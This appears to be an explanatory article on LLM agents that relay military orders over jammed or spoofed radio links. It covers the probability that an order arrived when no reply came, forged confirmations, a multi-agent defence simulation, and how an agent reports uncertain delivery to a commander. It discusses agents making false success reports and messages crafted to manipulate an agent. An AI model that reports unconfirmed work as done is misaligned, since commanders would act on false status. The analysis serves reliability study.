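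When only the reply was missing, frontier models in Li's tests rarely repeated an action, because they could check the service's records before retrying. To check C's inbox, however, the headquarters may need the same link that has just failed. The check would then return "unknown" until the link recovered or someone found another route, such as a second radio or an aircraft.

Checking an outcome can be dangerous under radio silence because some terminals answer automatically, so a query from the headquarters could make C transmit and reveal its position. A harness that checks every action after a timeout would need a rule for when to leave an outcome unknown.

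When the agent resends an order, the message's date-time group could serve as an idempotency key, but only if the agent reuses it instead of writing a new message for each attempt.

According to MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, a process may keep running after its operators lose control, though not necessarily in the state they want. In Dallas in 2017, for example, operators couldn't switch off false siren alarms from their emergency headquarters. An agent that sends "return to base" to a drone and gets no reply shouldn't report that it has ended the mission, because the drone may still be carrying it out.

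A delivered message can still arrive too late to be useful. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* that an update may reach an agent after the agent has reasoned from old information. Two agents can then act on different information about the same situation, even though the network delivered every message.

### Where the jammer is

A jammer near C mostly blocks orders, and one near the headquarters mostly blocks replies. The formula for unanswered requests shows how much this matters:

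P(order arrived | no reply) = (1 − q)r / (q + (1 − q)r)

As before, q is the chance of losing the order, and r is the chance of losing the reply to an order that arrived. Suppose the jammer blocks 90% of the messages to the receiver near it, and 10% of the messages in the other direction are lost.

| Position of the jammer | Orders lost (q) | Replies lost (r) | Silences per 100 orders | Order arrived, given silence |
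|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near C | 90% | 10% | 91 | 1% |
| Near the headquarters | 10% | 90% | 91 | 89% |

With the jammer near C, only ten of 100 orders arrive. C answers all ten and the network loses one reply, so C has the order in one of the 91 cases where no reply gets back. With the jammer near the headquarters, 90 orders arrive and the network loses 81 of the replies, so C has the order in 81 of the 91.

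The number of silences is the same because the chance of silence, q + r − qr, doesn't change when q and r swap values. If the two positions are equally likely, C has the order in 82 of 182 silent cases, or 45%, but this average is far from the actual share in either position.

The headquarters can often narrow this down by listening, which doesn't require anyone to break radio silence. If it hears other stations clearly on C's frequency, a jammer near its own receiver is unlikely. If it suddenly hears nobody, its receiver may be the problem, and C may well have the order. But a tool that returns only "timed out" gives the agent none of this evidence, so the harness would have to pass on what the radio was receiving.

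With the jammer near C, three independent attempts have only a 27% chance of delivering at least one copy. With the jammer near the headquarters, they have a 97% chance of delivering at least two, which is a problem if a second copy would do harm. In both cases, using a different channel would be better than resending.

### When an enemy chooses what fails

These calculations treat each loss as random. An enemy could let the orders to A and B through and block only C's, so that two outposts move without the third. The network's usual loss rate would then be of little use to the agent in judging whether C received its order. Three attempts over the same link wouldn't be independent either, because an enemy who blocked the first could block the others.

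An enemy can make confirmations untrustworthy by forging replies. Suppose the jammer is near C, so 90 of 100 orders are lost, and the enemy answers half of those 90 in C's name. The headquarters receives 45 forged confirmations and nine genuine ones. About 17% of the confirmations are genuine, and an agent that believed all of them would make 45 false success reports.

Authentication codes make forgery much harder, but an authenticated message can still be false. An enemy who has captured C's radio and its codes could send a false confirmation that passes every check. Hu and colleagues add that an authenticated message may still contain text meant to manipulate the agent reading it. An agent should therefore tell the commander what evidence it has, such as "C's terminal returned an authenticated receipt at 17:12".

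### A defence game with lost messages

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested how lost messages affect teams of language-model agents. In their simulation, four defenders had to keep two or four intruders out of a protected area for 40 seconds. A language model chose each intruder's next task once a second, and separate control software did the steering.

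The researchers compared three kinds of defending team:

- In the commander team, one defender's model assigned a task to every defender.
- In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks using its own information, and an automatic auction settled conflicts.
- In the independent team, each defender took the task it rated highest, without an auction.

They ran each team from 30 starting arrangements with both numbers of intruders and varied the network, for 900 episodes in total. All the agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model much less capable than the best models of December 2026.

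Leaving out the episodes with falsified reports, intruders got through in 32% of episodes against the commander team, 29% against the independent team and 15% against the consensus team. The next table gives the change in this breach rate compared with a perfect network, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Network problem | Commander team | Consensus team |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered message losses | 2 or less either way | 2 or less either way |
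| Losses in bursts | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) |
| Falsified reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) |
| Limited radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) |

The commander team's breach rate rose by 10 to 18 points under the last three problems, and the consensus team's by at most 5. But the interval excludes zero only for limited radio range, so the evidence for the other increases is weak.

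Scattered losses probably did little harm because the defenders exchanged information ten times a second. The network lost 30% of these exchanges, but the chance of losing ten in a row on one link was about six in a million. A headquarters can't repeat an order that often, especially to a unit that is trying to stay hidden.

Limited range was a harder problem, because a defender with no teammate nearby received nothing however often the others transmitted. Defenders received only 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed their tasks. In one episode, the commander's orders to chase one intruder never got through. The commander dropped out of the game at 32.2 seconds, and a defender who had been out of reach took over and went after that intruder at 33.0 seconds. The intruder got in 1.1 seconds later.

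The consensus team's radio network broke up even more often than the commander team's. Defenders that couldn't exchange bids sometimes chose the same task, but they could still act on the information they had. Ullah and colleagues think this is why the consensus team coped better.

A stronger model helped the commander deal with false information. With GPT-6.1 Sol in command, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes on a perfect network and 4 of 60 with falsified reports, compared with 15 and 22 for the low-cost model. The researchers didn't test the stronger commander with lost messages or limited range, and better judgement alone wouldn't get an order to a defender that was out of range.

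A game like this can show how the same agents perform when only the network or the way they share decisions changes. Its breach rates don't apply to real defences, because the simulation paused while the models generated their responses and every defender always had its teammates' exact positions. The low-cost commander also rarely ordered scouting, which may explain part of its higher breach rate.

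The simulation also left out much of what makes orders hard to confirm. A lost exchange erased messages in both directions, so the researchers couldn't test a jammer that blocks only orders or only replies. The falsified reports misstated an intruder's location, but none misstated whether a defender had received an order.

The game also doesn't measure false success. The input to the commander's model included the last order it had issued to each defender, but not whether the order had arrived, and the model never had to report to a person. Li's agents had to report after lost replies, but they used simulated business services with no jammer, radio silence or forged messages. Neither study shows how often an agent would wrongly tell an officer that every unit had its orders.

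### The outposts at 17:50

At 17:50, the commander asks the agent whether the three outposts are ready to move. The agent has found the order in A's inbox. According to its log, the gateway rejected B's address at 17:00. C hasn't answered any of the three copies of the order sent to it, but the headquarters can hear other stations clearly on C's frequency.

The agent should write:

> B does not have the order, because the gateway rejected its address at 17:00. A has the order and may already be moving. I cannot tell whether C has it. C has not answered any of the three copies, and we can hear other stations on its frequency, so the problem is probably at C's end. Please call B and C by another channel now, and decide whether A should wait.

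B comes first because its status is certain and the commander can still act on it. The evidence about C supports "probably", but doesn't rule out that C received the order and its transmitter failed. If C is under radio silence, the commander can still send the order by another channel and tell C not to answer.

Each wrong report would lead the commander to a different mistake:

| Report at 17:50 | What is wrong with it | Likely cost |
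|---|---|---|
| "All three have the order" | False about B, unsupported about C | Nobody calls B or C, and A may move alone |
| "A and B have the order, C does not" | False about B, unsupported about C | The commander spends the last ten minutes on C, and B stays where it is |
| "The order failed" | False about A | The commander plans as if A were still in place, though it may be moving |
| "B and C do not have the order" | Unsupported about C | The commander may let others fire into ground that C is crossing |
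| "All three are unknown" | Leaves out what the agent knows about A and B | The commander loses time checking A before helping B |

Even the accurate report comes late, because the gateway had logged B's rejection at 17:00. If B needs 20 minutes to pack up, a call at 17:51 can't get it moving by 18:00.

The commander could have reduced the risk beforehand by telling the outposts to prepare, but to move only when they received a second message, "go". The headquarters would send it only after all three had confirmed the first. A would then be less likely to move alone, but the generals' problem would remain, because "go" could still reach A and not C.
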